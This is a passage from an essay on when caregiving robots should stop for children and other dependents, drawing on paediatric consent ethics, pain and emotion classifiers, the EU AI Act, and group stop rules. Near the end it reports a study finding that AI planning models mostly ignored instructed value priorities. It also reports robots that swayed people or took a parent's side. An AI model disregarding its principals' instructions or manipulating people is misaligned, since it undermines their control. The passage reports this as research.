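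Under *pediatric decision making*, part of the American Medical Association's code of ethics, doctors and parents should respect a child's refusal to assent unless immediate treatment is essential to save the child's life or to "avert serious, irreversible harm". When there is time, they should find out why the child refuses. Taken literally, this would let a four-year-old turn down a routine vaccination, yet clinics vaccinate crying four-year-olds every day. The rule makes more sense alongside the principle just before it, that the duty to seek assent grows with the child's maturity. A ten-year-old who has understood the explanation and says no has refused assent, but it is less clear that anyone could have asked a four-year-old for assent in the first place.

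Hospital doctors also distinguish between optional and essential treatments. According to *Procedure and Treatment Refusal in Pediatric Practice*, an account of refusals at a Saudi children's hospital, refusing an optional treatment raises no ethical issue. If the treatment is essential, the clinician has to weigh the seriousness of the condition and the risks and benefits, and should avoid pressure and force as far as possible.

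Research rules give a child's objection more weight, because a study may do nothing for the child who takes part. US federal regulations require assent from children whom an ethics board considers capable of giving it. The board may waive this if the study offers an important health benefit that the child can't get elsewhere, such as an experimental cancer drug. Parents may then enrol a child who objects. Dutch law is stricter and forbids research on a minor who resists it. Since small children resist many things, Dutch paediatricians wrote a code of conduct to help researchers recognise resistance. The code relies heavily on comparing the child's behaviour with how that child normally reacts, which usually means asking the parents.

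Both sets of ideas may apply to a caregiving robot. Brushing a child's teeth is care, but recording the session to train the company's next model is closer to research, and the child gains nothing from being recorded. A parent might reasonably insist on the brushing when the child objects, but would have no good reason to insist on the recording.

Nurses are often the ones who hold a child still, so they have to deal with physical resistance. In Britain, the Royal College of Nursing tells them to agree beforehand with the parents and the child how, when and for how long they will hold the child, and to use no more force than they need. It distinguishes this kind of holding, which helps a willing child through something painful, from restraint against the child's will. The dental guidance adds that clinicians should distinguish real safety needs from convenience or the wish to see more patients,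 and should record their reasons whenever a patient could take only a limited part in the decision.

A robot has less excuse than a nurse for continuing out of convenience when a child is uncomfortable. A nurse with eleven other patients can't wait forty minutes for a child to calm down, but a robot in a family bathroom usually can, because it has no shift to finish and doesn't lose patience. Since it doesn't tire, it could also go on too long, but designers can choose whether it continues or waits.

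International law supports listening to the child but doesn't give the child a veto. Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every UN member except the United States has ratified, children who can form their own views have the right to express them in all matters affecting them. Adults must give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity. The UN committee that oversees the treaty has said that this includes very young children, who may express a view through play, body language or facial expressions. Article 5 protects the right of parents, and of others legally responsible for the child, to give direction and guidance in keeping with the child's "evolving capacities". A robot isn't legally responsible for anyone, so it has no Article 5 rights, and any direction it gives has to come from an adult. That adult should direct less as the child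 grows more capable, which suggests that the robot's settings should be different for a nine-year-old than for a four-year-old.

### How consent changes what a robot may do

The medical rules apply to particular professions, but Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions Are the Norm*, ask more generally how a person's agreement changes what a robot may do. Studies have found, for example, that people prefer a robot to approach from the front. But a person about to be hit by a car would agree to a shove from behind if there were time to ask, and a robot with a fixed rule against approaching from behind wouldn't give it.

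They borrow their categories from the law of torts, under which people who wrong others owe them compensation. Touching someone harmfully is a tort, and consent can make the same contact acceptable, as it does in a boxing match. Two of the categories bear directly on a child in a bathroom:

- Actual consent is a person's real willingness, which is a state of mind. The person may express it in words, or others may infer it from conduct, as when someone holds out a glass to be filled.
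- Apparent consent is a reasonable but mistaken belief that the person is willing. A nurse takes the blood pressure of a patient who has never seen a doctor and, unknown to the nurse, hates being touched. The nurse has an excuse, but Sarathy and colleagues hold that the act itself is still morally wrong.

The same distinction applies to assent. A child who stands still with an open mouth may be willing, or may be standing there because Dad said to let the robot do it. In the second case the robot has only apparent assent. It can reasonably start brushing, but it has less permission than it seems to. Once the child says "stop", even apparent assent is gone, because nobody could reasonably still believe that the child is willing.

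Permission also covers only the act it was given for. In another of their examples, a head waiter asks a guest "May I?", the guest extends his arms, and the waiter takes his coat. The same gesture would not permit the waiter to search him. Similarly, a child who opens their mouth for a toothbrush has not agreed to flossing or to having their head held still. The robot needs to ask again before doing either.

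A parent's permission can make the brushing lawful without making the child willing. Doctors have treated permission and willingness as separate for decades, but the robot's software merges them if it stores a single "consent" value that the parent sets to "yes" by tapping a phone.

Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, doubt that people can give informed consent to social robots even when they have been told everything. A social robot smiles, hesitates and makes eye contact, and people respond to these signals by instinct. They do so even when they know the robot feels nothing, just as film audiences grow attached to characters they know are invented. Berzuk and colleagues cite experiments in which robots got people to pour orange juice over a plant and to take a wrong turn during a staged evacuation. A robot may also mislead people about what it is doing, for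 example by closing its eyes while it keeps watching through a camera elsewhere on its body.

These examples are mostly about adults. Children probably find it even harder to refuse a robot, since they may see robots as friends and have told them secrets that they wouldn't tell an adult. A friendly robot's design encourages a child to say "yes", so a "yes" is weak evidence of willingness, and a "no" given despite that encouragement is better evidence of what the child wants. This is another reason to let a child's objection stop the robot but not to let a child's agreement unlock anything risky. Some children will say no only because the robot frightens them, but that is also a good reason for it to back off.

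Berzuk and colleagues use a robot for autistic children as their running example. In an earlier study by Shamsuddin and colleagues, a boy spent about 15 minutes with a Nao robot, showed fewer autistic behaviours than he did in class and made more eye contact with the robot than with his teacher. The researchers considered this a success. It may well have been, but McBride's account of shutting down suggests that the boy may have been holding back his reactions, and counting behaviours can't distinguish that from calm.

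### Where children accept a robot's control

In a 75-minute design session, Pu, Rogers and colleagues (2026, *Who's the Boss?*) asked 17 children aged six to nine when a robot should take control, share it or defer to them, and whether it mattered if the robot was a teacher, a classmate or a "mentee" that learns from the child.

| Children resisted the robot's control | Children were more open to it |
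|---|---|
| In areas that adults normally regulate | In areas where they felt less competent |
| In areas tied to their own skill or self-expression | Where the robot could stand in for an adult's control, since they saw it as a less legitimate authority |

They gave teacher robots some autonomy, wanted classmate robots to behave as equals and expected mentee robots to defer.

It is hard to say whether children would resist or welcome a robot with a toothbrush. Adults regulate toothbrushing, which points towards resistance, but children in the design session sometimes welcomed a robot as a substitute for an adult's control, perhaps because they could argue with it. If so, a robot that never yields would lose the quality that made it acceptable. This is only a suggestion, because the session had 17 children, none as young as four.

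A child may expect to be able to refuse a robot that a parent introduces as a younger helper, but not one introduced as a teacher. The child's power to stop the robot shouldn't depend on how the parent introduced it.

Adults who work with vulnerable children also want the child to have some control. In *Designing Social Robots for Inclusive Child Wellbeing Assessment* (Dogan, Geijer-Simpson and colleagues, 2026), two parents and 12 professionals discussed robots that would assess the wellbeing of children aged 8 to 11. The parents had children with developmental language disorder, which makes it hard to understand or use spoken language, and the professionals supported either children with the disorder or refugee children. One parent thought her son would open up to a robot that did very little and let him take the lead, because he was tired of people telling him what to do. Professionals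 working with refugee children warned that a robot that demands obedience could bring back the children's memories of being controlled by other people.

They also doubted that anyone could predict what would upset a particular child. One recalled a person who was upset by grass because a snake had bitten her as she fled through a forest. Another thought it better to have a safety routine ready for whatever happened than to try to foresee it. This favours a general right to stop over a list of forbidden topics, because no list could anticipate every cause of distress, such as grass or a sore gum.

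The participants expected the robot to need help. A professional who supports children with language difficulties imagined an adult in the room who would notice when a child had had enough and cue the robot to move on. Several pointed out that children try to please adults and look for the answer the adult wants, so a child may not object even when they want to. No children took part in these discussions, and the robot would ask questions and play games rather than wash children. The advice to keep an adult nearby seems, if anything, more important for a robot that washes them.

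### Which care can wait?

In most cases, whether the robot should halt depends on how soon harm would follow if nobody carried out the care act, how far the act intrudes on the child's body, and whether it can wait for an adult or a better moment. Intrusiveness is a reason to stop, and urgency is a reason to continue. If the act can wait, the robot rarely has a good reason to overrule the child. The table uses these three features to apply the paediatric rules to a robot.

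| Care act | Urgency | Intrusiveness | Can it wait? | What the robot should do if the child objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a child back from traffic | Seconds | High, but brief | No | Keep hold, call an adult, and let go once the danger has passed or the adult says so |
| Emergency medicine, such as an adrenaline injection for a severe allergic reaction | Minutes | High | No | Call for help at once and proceed only if an adult has authorised it, now or in advance |
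| Fastening a car seat | None until the car moves | Moderate | Yes, if the car stays parked | Stop fastening, keep the car parked and fetch an adult |
| A prescribed dose of antibiotics | Hours | Moderate | Usually for a short while | Stop, offer a choice of spoon or drink, try again later and call the parent before the dose is late |
| Changing a soiled nappy | Under an hour | High and intimate | Briefly | Pause, reassure the child and hand over to an adult if the objection continues |
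| Toothbrushing | Low tonight, higher after many missed evenings | High, inside the mouth | Yes | Stop, ask why, try once more if the child agrees, then leave it and tell the parent |
| Washing hair | Low | Moderate | Yes, apart from rinsing out soap | Stop washing, offer the child the shower head or a cloth, and call an adult if soap remains |
| A game, a lesson or a hug | None | Low to moderate | Indefinitely | Stop and wait for the child to start again |

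The robot may carry on against the child's objection only in the first two rows, which both meet the AMA's test of immediate, serious harm. In the other rows, an adult can still overrule the child in person. The same act can fall in different rows depending on the circumstances. For example, washing greasy hair is not urgent, but washing out spilled bleach is.

If a four-year-old says "stop" while the robot is brushing their teeth, the robot should take the brush out immediately and let the child spit. It should then try to find out what was wrong, as a doctor should when a child refuses treatment, by asking questions the child can answer by pointing. If the gum is sore, the robot should avoid that side and tell the parent. If the toothpaste is the problem, the child can choose another.

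The robot might also offer the child the brush. McBride cites a principle from care homes that staff should never do for residents what residents can do for themselves, even with difficulty. A four-year-old brushes badly, but that hardly matters on a single evening, and the child may well let the robot finish the back teeth afterwards. The robot should resume only when the child opens their mouth or says yes, not just because the child has been silent for ten seconds.

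If the child refuses again, the robot stops trying for the night and messages the parent. It shouldn't hold the child's head or keep asking until the child gives in. After two or three missed evenings in a row, brushing is more urgent, and the parent should do it in person. The parent may decide to hold the child and finish brushing, and can then see whether this is the usual bedtime fuss or a tooth that needs a dentist.

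## Can a machine tell distress from ordinary protest?

A machine can't reliably tell distress from ordinary protest, at least not in a home. Some software recognises pain in children's faces with few mistakes in hospital tests, but software that reads emotions or detects crying does much worse on spontaneous behaviour and home recordings. The hospital tests also compared children in pain with children who were not in pain. A robot brushing a child's teeth has a harder task, because a child with a sore gum and a child who would rather be playing may both cry, turn away and say "stop".

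### From a signal to a halt

| Signal | What the robot would measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Speech such as "stop" or "ow" | A toothbrush muffles speech, and children also say "stop" in play |
| Crying | The pitch, loudness and rhythm of sounds | The sound may come from a sibling or the television |
| Facial expression | Movements of the brows, eyes and mouth | The robot's own arm may hide the face |
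| Pulling away | Force against the arm, or a turned head | The child may be reaching for a toy |
| Going still | A lack of movement and sound | It looks like cooperation |
| Heart rate | A wearable sensor, or slight colour changes in the skin on video | Fear, fever and running about all raise it |

To use these signals, the robot needs a classifier, a program that learns from examples that people have labelled. *Automated Vision-Based Sensing of Paediatric Pain Using 2D-Facial Landmark Trajectories* (Fabila, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a pain classifier tested at a children's hospital in Singapore. The classifier locates 478 points on the child's face in a video, corrects for the angle of the head and analyses how the points move during one second. It then scores that second for "pain" and "no pain" and outputs the label with the higher score.

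A robot's designer could instead have the robot halt whenever the pain score is above a chosen threshold, such as 0.3. A lower threshold raises both the detector's sensitivity (the share of real cases it catches) and its false-positive rate (the share of harmless moments that set off an alarm).

The best threshold for pausing the robot depends on how bad each mistake is. If missing real distress is 19 times as bad as pausing for nothing, the robot should pause whenever the probability of distress is above 5%, because at 5% the expected harm from each mistake is equal. This assumes that the detector's scores are accurate probabilities, which engineers have to check. *Machine learning classification of EEG responses to pain-related vs non-pain-related stimulus*, a study of premature babies' brain activity during heel pricks, makes a similar argument. It considers sensitivity the main measure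 because doctors may not treat pain that nobody notices. Its classifier caught between 75% and 88% of the responses to pain, depending on the babies' age.

Combining signals usually helps. *AVPENet*, a system for newborns and adults, estimates pain on a scale from 0 to 10. Its average error was 1.47 points with sound alone, 1.23 with the face alone and 0.89 with both.

### Pain in hospital

Fabila and colleagues filmed 125 children aged 6 to 17 before and after surgery. They tested the classifier on children it had not learned from. It caught 315 of the 322 one-second clips that showed pain (98%) and raised false alarms on 48 of the 1,610 clips that did not (3%).

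These results are excellent, but the conditions were easy. Most of the children had come for a circumcision and had little pain afterwards, and a phone filmed them from the front while nobody was touching their faces. If the robot checked every second, a 3% error rate would produce three or four false alarms during a two-minute brushing. A designer could reduce false alarms by requiring several positive checks in a row, but the robot would then take longer to stop.

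The labels also came from nurses who watched the videos, so the classifier learned to match their judgments. Fabila and colleagues acknowledge that it may respond to anxiety, distress or tiredness as well as pain. That would matter less for stopping a robot than for prescribing medication, because a child's fear is also a good reason to pause the robot.

In *Evaluation of Pain in Infants of the First 100 Days of Age*, Acikgoz, Yigit and Celik (2026) recorded 1,000 newborns in a Turkish intensive care unit, all between one and five days old despite the title. Their model combined images and sound, and correctly classified 82% of the 100 babies set aside for testing. A review of 18 studies, *Identification of technology-based models and efficacy of digital-based pain facial expression assessment*, concluded that such tools are adequate overall for detecting children's pain but still need to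 take better account of particular groups of children.

### Emotions and crying outside the laboratory

Reading a child's emotions is harder. In *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026) tested five face-reading models trained almost entirely on adult faces. On posed studio photographs of children, the models named the right emotion 66% to 96% of the time. On more varied photographs of children aged two to eight, they were right 49% to 64% of the time. Untrained adults average 66% on the same collection, so the best models judged the photographs nearly as well as an adult stranger would.

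The models did much worse on video of spontaneous reactions. In one set with six emotions, the five models were right between 30% and 42% of the time, while always answering "happy" would have been right 34% of the time. All five also tended to mistake fear for surprise.

They often misread open mouths as surprise. Accuracy on the varied photographs was 69% when the child's mouth was closed and 46% when it was open, as it would be during toothbrushing.

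Hallmen and colleagues fixed much of this by retraining only the last step of each model on photographs of children. One model's accuracy on open mouths rose from 49% to 85%, and training on just 10 to 25 children gave most of the benefit. But the improvement mostly disappeared on other collections of children's photographs, so a robot maker would need recordings of its own robot brushing children's teeth in real bathrooms. A large general-purpose model might do better because it could follow the conversation and take into account that it is bedtime, but this study tested only specialised face models.

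Cry detectors have a similar problem. *Infant Cry Detection Using Causal Temporal Representation* (2025) notes that methods with impressive results on public collections do significantly worse on real-world recordings. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (Li, Lavechin and colleagues, 2025) reviews an older experiment in which detectors trained in a laboratory had an F1 score of 65.6% there and 23.6% on home recordings. F1 is high only if a detector catches most cries and most of its alarms are correct.

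Recordings made at home are noisy. People talk over each other, and a recorder in a child's pocket picks up the rubbing of clothes. Li and colleagues add that even trained listeners can be unsure whether a baby is crying or just fussing. A robot would have to make a similar distinction, and a classifier can't learn it well from labels that people are unsure about.

Newer audio models don't remove the difficulty by themselves. In *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?* (2026), simple retraining on infant cries gave erratic results and collapsed where it should have worked best. Training on home recordings helps more. A detector used in *Variation in Everyday Maternal Sensitivity Predicts Infants’ Real‐Time Physiological Regulation* had agreed with human listeners about 90% to 95% of the time in validation tests, but its F1 score was only 53%. Babies are not in distress for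 most of the day, so even a detector that never raised an alarm would usually agree with the listeners. The researchers had people check every segment the detector flagged, which a robot can't do while bathing a child.

### Why most halts could be false alarms

An example with invented numbers shows how much the rarity of distress matters. Suppose a robot spends ten hours a day with a child and checks for distress once a minute, or 600 times a day. The child is really distressed during 12 of those checks (2%). The detector recognizes distress in 90% of the checks where it is present and wrongly reports it in 5% of the others.

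On an average day it catches 10.8 of the 12 real cases. But 5% of the other 588 windows also set it off, which adds 29.4 false alarms. The robot halts about 40 times, and only 27% of those halts are warranted. In general, if *p* is the share of windows with distress, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate:

warranted share of halts = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. The first and last rows below are also invented, but the pattern is typical.

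| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alarms | Warranted halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 1% | 8.4 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 59% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 10.8 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 27% |
| Low | 98% | 15% | 11.8 | 0.2 | 88.2 | 12% |

The same arithmetic applies to the Singapore pain detector. 87% of its alarms were correct, but about one in six of the clips showed pain. If only 2% of the clips had shown pain, the same error rates would have made about 40% of its alarms correct.

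Whether 29 false alarms a day are tolerable depends on what the robot does after each one. A five-second pause every twenty minutes is a small nuisance, and even the low threshold might be acceptable if the robot only paused and asked "Does that hurt?" If every alarm ended the bath or sent the parent a message, the family would probably switch the detector off within a week.

The robot could also run the detector only when distress is more likely. If 6 of the 30 minutes spent washing and brushing contained distress, the middle setting would catch 5.4 of those 6 and raise 1.2 false alarms, so 82% of the halts would be warranted. The robot would miss distress during play, but it has less physical power over the child then.

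According to *Advances in Infant Cry Paralinguistic Classification*, babies cry for about 25 minutes a day in their first week and for nearly two and a quarter hours a day by six weeks. A cry detector would therefore pick up plenty of real crying, but stopping the robot would often be the wrong response. A robot that stopped rocking a baby because the baby was crying would probably make things worse.

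### Laughter, silence and other hard cases

A child who is being tickled may laugh and shout "stop" at the same time. People laugh when tickled even if they hate it, so laughter is weak evidence that the child is enjoying it. Face-reading software would probably get this wrong, since happiness was the only state that Hallmen and colleagues' models detected clearly better than chance in one of their video sets. A mistaken stop interrupts the fun for only a few seconds, so the robot should stop tickling when the child says "stop" and start again only if the child asks for more.

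The same rule works for children who shout "stop" as a game, to see the robot freeze. The case is harder when a child does this to put off bedtime, but the robot should still stop and let an adult deal with the delay. It shouldn't decide from the child's grin that the "stop" wasn't serious, because facial expressions are its least reliable evidence and "stop" is the clearest thing the child can say.

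A child who freezes is more worrying because they don't cry, pull away or speak, so nothing sets off the alarm. A detector trained on crying and grimacing will miss their distress. A rising heart rate might reveal it, although Fabila and colleagues warn that fear, agitation, fever and medication all affect such measurements. A simpler precaution is to make the robot ask for cooperation repeatedly. It could take the toothbrush out every twenty seconds and continue only when the child opens their mouth again. This reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, because an obedient child might open their mouth even when unhappy.

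Children who cannot speak may object with a gesture, a picture card or a tablet that speaks for them, and the robot should treat these as it would a spoken "stop". Distress detection is weakest for many of these children. Fabila and colleagues excluded children with significant cognitive impairment or global developmental delay because their faces may respond differently. The nurses' pain scale in that study allows for individual signs, so a carer can record that a particular child hums or bites her hand when something hurts. Parents could write a similar list for the robot.

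The Singapore study also excluded autistic children. *A Hybrid Deep Learning Framework for Emotion Recognition in Children with Autism* (2025) used recordings of autistic children moving freely near a Nao robot, which called each child's name. Only 19,322 of 48,891 video frames (40%) contained a usable image of a face, so most of the time the software had no expression to classify. Even a clear image might not help with a child who rocks or flaps their hands, since some children do this when upset and others when delighted. And because some autistic children shut down, as McBride warns, calm behaviour is especially weak evidence of an autistic child's willingness.

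Face-based pain tools such as PainChek already exist for people with dementia, and *Facial expression recognition for emotion perception*, a 2026 review, calls the accuracy of such tools satisfactory. But they are designed to detect pain, and an old man who doesn't want his hair washed may not be in pain. He may be frightened because he doesn't understand why a machine is wetting his head. He may also forget an agreed signal between washes, so the robot has to treat a push against its arm as a "stop".

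### Agreeing on a signal beforehand

Many dentists ask patients to raise a hand if they want a break. The dentist then has no need to work out whether a wince means pain, fear or a dislike of the taste. A caregiving robot could use an agreed word, gesture or button in the same way. (Where to put a button is a matter for the design.)

An explicit signal, such as a button press, lets the child decide when to stop the robot instead of leaving the decision to a classifier that infers distress from signs such as wincing. Explicit signals are also much easier to test. An engineer can press a button ten thousand times and count the failures, but nobody can check a classifier's inferences against what the children actually felt.

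Each kind of explicit signal has a weakness. Speech software is built mainly for adults, as Li and colleagues point out, and it will make even more mistakes with a four-year-old whose mouth is full of toothpaste foam. A raised hand works better during toothbrushing, if the camera can see it. An unusual code word would not be confused with words shouted in a game, but a frightened child will forget it and shout "no", so the robot would have to obey ordinary words too.

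Explicit stop signals depend on the child knowing the signal, remembering it and daring to use it. Babies can't do this, and neither can a child who has frozen, so a classifier that infers distress is worth having as a supplement. An explicit "stop" should halt the robot at once, whatever the classifier's score. A high distress score without a "stop" should make the robot pause and ask. A low score should never cancel a child's "stop" or serve as permission to restart, because the classifier isn't accurate enough to overrule the child.

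### What European law allows

In the European Union, the law may forbid a robot from reading a child's emotions. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, but *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, still lists the ban among prohibited practices.

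The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the ban, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The ban covers inferring emotions from biometric data such as faces, voices and movements. Software may detect pain and tiredness because they count as physical states. It may also detect that someone is frowning or has raised their voice, as long as it doesn't infer that the person is angry.

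A nursery robot is therefore allowed to look for a sore gum but not for frustration, even though the crying may sound the same. The Future of Privacy Forum's legal analysis, *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, describes the line between pain and emotion as thin and the rule as likely to be hard to apply. A pain detector that also responds to anxiety, as the Singapore one may, would be a difficult case. The nursery would face less legal risk with a robot that halts when a child pushes its arm or presses a button, because the robot would not have to infer the child's feelings.

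Some nurseries may not count as education institutions. The guidelines include public and private institutions and pupils of any age, but say that education authorities normally accredit or approve such institutions. A preschool within the school system is almost certainly covered, while a crèche that only minds babies might not be. Either way, the nursery is a workplace, so its managers are not allowed to use the robot to monitor the staff's moods.

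The exceptions are narrow. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, and the test in the guidelines includes whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose. For toothbrushing, a button or a raised hand often would. The medical exception covers certified medical devices and can include help for autistic pupils, but it doesn't extend to monitoring children's general wellbeing. The guidelines place care robots used in the medical field outside the ban, so a hospital has more freedom than a nursery.

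A family home is normally outside the ban too. The ban could still apply if the robot monitored a nanny, for whom the home is a workplace, or if a school required a child to use an emotion-reading robot for lessons. Otherwise the law classes emotion recognition at home as high-risk, so it is legal but subject to strict requirements. Those requirements will apply from 2 December 2027, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a later date, 2 August 2028, for high-risk AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. A robot whose emotion detector controls its stop might raise questions under both sets of rules. Data protection law and the AI Act's ban on exploiting children's vulnerabilities apply in the meantime. For now, a robot brushing a four-year-old's teeth at home could legally judge from her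 face that she is upset, but a robot doing the same at her preschool could not.

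## Can the people being cared for decide together?

Siblings, a nursery group or the residents of a care home can agree on many rules for a robot they share, but they shouldn't have to agree before it stops. Agreeing takes time, and the robot may be hurting only one of them.

### The consensus model

On the consensus model, a shared robot's conduct is acceptable if the people it looks after agree to it. Part of the appeal is that the rules are made by the people who live with the robot, rather than by a manufacturer who has never met them or a care-home manager who goes home at night. Some rules also have to apply to everyone who shares the robot. It can brush one child's teeth gently and another's firmly, but it can't play music for one child and stay silent for another in the same room.

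Deciding together suits anything the robot does that affects everyone at once, such as playing music, reading a story or driving quickly down a corridor. It doesn't suit toothbrushing, because only the child whose teeth are being brushed can feel whether it hurts. A sibling at the bathroom door should be able to stop the robot, but shouldn't vote on whether the brushing continues.

The timing of the group's decision also matters. Three children can spend a Saturday morning working out rules with their mother, and change them the following week if they turn out badly. But a child who agrees on Saturday to a hair wash may still hate it on Sunday, so an agreement made beforehand can't replace a stop. Agreeing in the moment to stop the robot is much harder, because the children have only seconds to decide, and a child with a toothbrush in their mouth can't ask the others what they think.

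### Three stop rules compared

Suppose, for illustration, that three children share a robot, and that each independently objects to real wrongdoing with probability 0.7 and to harmless conduct with probability 0.1. If any one of them may stop the robot, wrongdoing continues only when all three stay silent, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If all three must object, the probability of stopping wrongdoing is only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%.

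| Who must object | Wrongdoing caught | Harmless conduct halted |
|---|---|---|
| Any one child | 97.3% | 27.1% |
| Two of the three | 78.4% | 2.8% |
| All three | 34.3% | 0.1% |

Requiring all three to object is a bad rule, since the robot would carry on through about two-thirds of its wrongdoing. The choice between the any-one rule and the two-of-three rule is closer. If the robot does something wrong on 2% of occasions, then over 1,000 occasions the any-one rule catches about four more cases but causes about 238 more false alarms, or about 63 for each extra case. If each halt lasts ten seconds, the children wait about ten minutes for each extra case caught. That is a short wait to catch a robot that is hurting someone, but it may be too long if the robot can only make minor mistakes.

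The any-one rule works less well in a big group. With 20 nursery children and the same probabilities, at least one child would object to harmless conduct 88% of the time, and the robot would stop. If five of the 20 had to object, the robot would stop on only 4% of harmless occasions and still stop for almost all wrongdoing. These figures strongly favor voting only if the same thing is happening to all 20 children and they judge it independently.

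### What if children copy one another?

Small children often don't judge independently. *Serious Play to Encourage Socialization between Unfamiliar Children* (2025) found that preschool children with a LEGO robot mimicked each other to start playing together. In a conformity experiment, children aged seven to nine copied robots' wrong answers.

Suppose that half the time the other two children simply do whatever the first child does, and that otherwise all three decide for themselves.

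| Who must object | Wrongdoing caught | Harmless conduct halted |
|---|---|---|
| Any one child | 83.7% | 18.6% |
| Two of the three | 74.2% | 6.4% |
| All three | 52.2% | 5.1% |

The rules now give more similar results. If the children always copied the first child, three objections would be no better evidence than one. Every rule would then catch 70% of wrongdoing and halt 10% of harmless conduct, the same as with a single child.

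Children may copy objections more readily than silence, or the reverse. If one "stop" always sets the others off, all three rules give the any-one figures in the first table, and a nursery robot that stops only after five objections will stop whenever one child starts to cry. If one calm child always keeps the others quiet, all three rules give the all-three figures, and the robot continues in most cases where it is doing wrong. A designer could reduce copying by giving each child a private way to object, but children in the same room will still be influenced by each other's faces.

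### Can people agree on rules for a care robot?

Vanderelst and Willems tested whether people agree on how a care robot should behave. They reasoned that if most people gave the same answers, engineers could build in agreed rules, but if answers varied widely, each user might have to adjust the robot before use. Their survey described a patient called Annie who refuses her medicine, and varied what would happen to her without it across eight non-fatal conditions, some mild and some severe. Respondents chose which of 12 actions they would let the robot take.

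In the results, published in 2020, agreement among the 223 Americans included in the analysis exceeded 75% for about half the combinations of action and condition. Respondents agreed that the robot may repeat its request and must never physically restrain Annie, whatever her condition. For the three most severe conditions, they also agreed that it could record her refusal and tell her doctor or someone she trusts. They disagreed about whether it should tell anyone when the condition was milder, and about how far it could limit her freedom when the condition was severe.

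So people can agree on some rules, but with 75% agreement, up to a quarter of them would have to live with a rule they reject. The respondents were members of the public answering online, and few worked in health care. They agreed about what a robot may do to Annie, whereas under the consensus model Annie and the other patients would be asked. Vanderelst and Willems expected more agreement about a real robot in a particular place. This is plausible, because people who read about an imaginary robot each imagine a different one.

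*Agency*, part of the online HRI Value Compass for robot designers, cites the rejection of restraint to support a general rule that a robot should never physically constrain or force its user. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale built the tool from a review of 43 publications and two focus groups with experts in the ethics of technology (*Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, 2025). The rule is sensible for an adult who refuses a pill, but a nursery robot that followed it literally would have to let go of a child at the kerb, a situation nobody in the survey was asked about.

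For *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) interviewed residents, caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders at a nursing home about a robot that would remind residents of therapy appointments and walk them there. All the groups agreed that a resident may refuse to go, but every group except the residents added that the robot should try to persuade the resident first. One therapist said staff always try at least twice, but doubted a robot could tell when to give up.

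The five residents also disagreed. One was happy for the robot to knock and come in, while another wanted it to ask permission. A vote would be a poor way to settle this, because the robot can follow a different rule for each resident's room. Voting makes more sense for the lounge, where they all have to accept the same behavior from the robot.

Even when a group agrees on a rule, the robot may not follow it. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten AI models of the kind that plan household robots' actions, using more than 8,000 computer-generated scenes in which values conflict. When left to choose, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When told to prioritise a value that went against these preferences, they chose the wrong action about 80% of the time. So if residents voted for more privacy, a robot run by one of these models might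 change its behaviour very little. The test used still pictures and written choices, so it doesn't show how often a working robot would break a rule, but the results are still a good reason to keep the stop separate from the model that plans the robot's actions.

### Who gives the orders now?

Care homes don't currently make decisions by consensus. In *Designing for Caregiving*, Stegner and Mutlu (2022) observed caregivers at a senior living community in the American Midwest and interviewed five of them about how a robot might help. All but one wanted the robot to follow a hierarchy of authority. One caregiver suggested that a nurse manager should program the robot's priorities, while caregivers could change its tasks as needed. Another recalled a resident who had said she wanted somebody to kill her, and pointed out that a robot must not do everything a resident asks.

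Stegner and Mutlu conclude that the robot should clear residents' requests with a caregiver. If a diabetic resident asks for sweets, it should check before fetching them. Checking first makes sense when a resident asks the robot to do something, but much less when she asks it to stop. The caregivers in assisted living were so busy that they sometimes had to leave one resident halfway through getting ready for bed to help another. A resident who needed a caregiver's approval to stop the robot might wait a long time while it kept washing her.

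The study is small, and Stegner and Mutlu acknowledge that they didn't ask the residents or their families. It is good evidence that staff want to direct the robot's work, but it doesn't show that residents would accept the same hierarchy. Caregivers could decide what the robot does, and residents could still stop it from doing those things to them.

Families also tend to use robots to carry out the parents' rules. For *Designing Robots for Families* (2026), Xu, Michaelis and colleagues put a reminder robot in eight homes for about four days. Parents liked having a seemingly neutral voice tell the children to tidy up or go to bed. But the robot wasn't always neutral. When one mother was arguing with her son about helping with dinner, she asked the robot if it had anything to say about family cooperation, and it spoke in favour of it. In another home, a boy answered a bedtime reminder with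 "shut up, robot". This mattered little because the robot could only talk, but a robot that could carry him to bed would need a rule for whether "shut up" means stop.

Xu and colleagues suggest involving parents to make reminders more effective, and they admit that children's voices are under-represented in their report. A related study, *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (Xu, Kirkorian and colleagues, 2026), includes more of the children's views. In it, a father trying out a prototype with his two daughters asked if he could turn off its answers to homework questions. One daughter begged him not to. The robot replied that it couldn't turn the function off, and suggested that she try the homework alone before asking for help. The prototype's designers had already made the decision, so neither the father nor the daughter could make it.

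### When a patient and a guardian disagree

A guardian is a relative or other person who makes decisions for someone who can't make them alone. *A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2022) argues that a robot acting only for the guardian may violate the patient's human rights, but a robot that always obeys the patient could do something terrible. In the paper's extreme example, a bedridden man orders the robot to drop him from a balcony.

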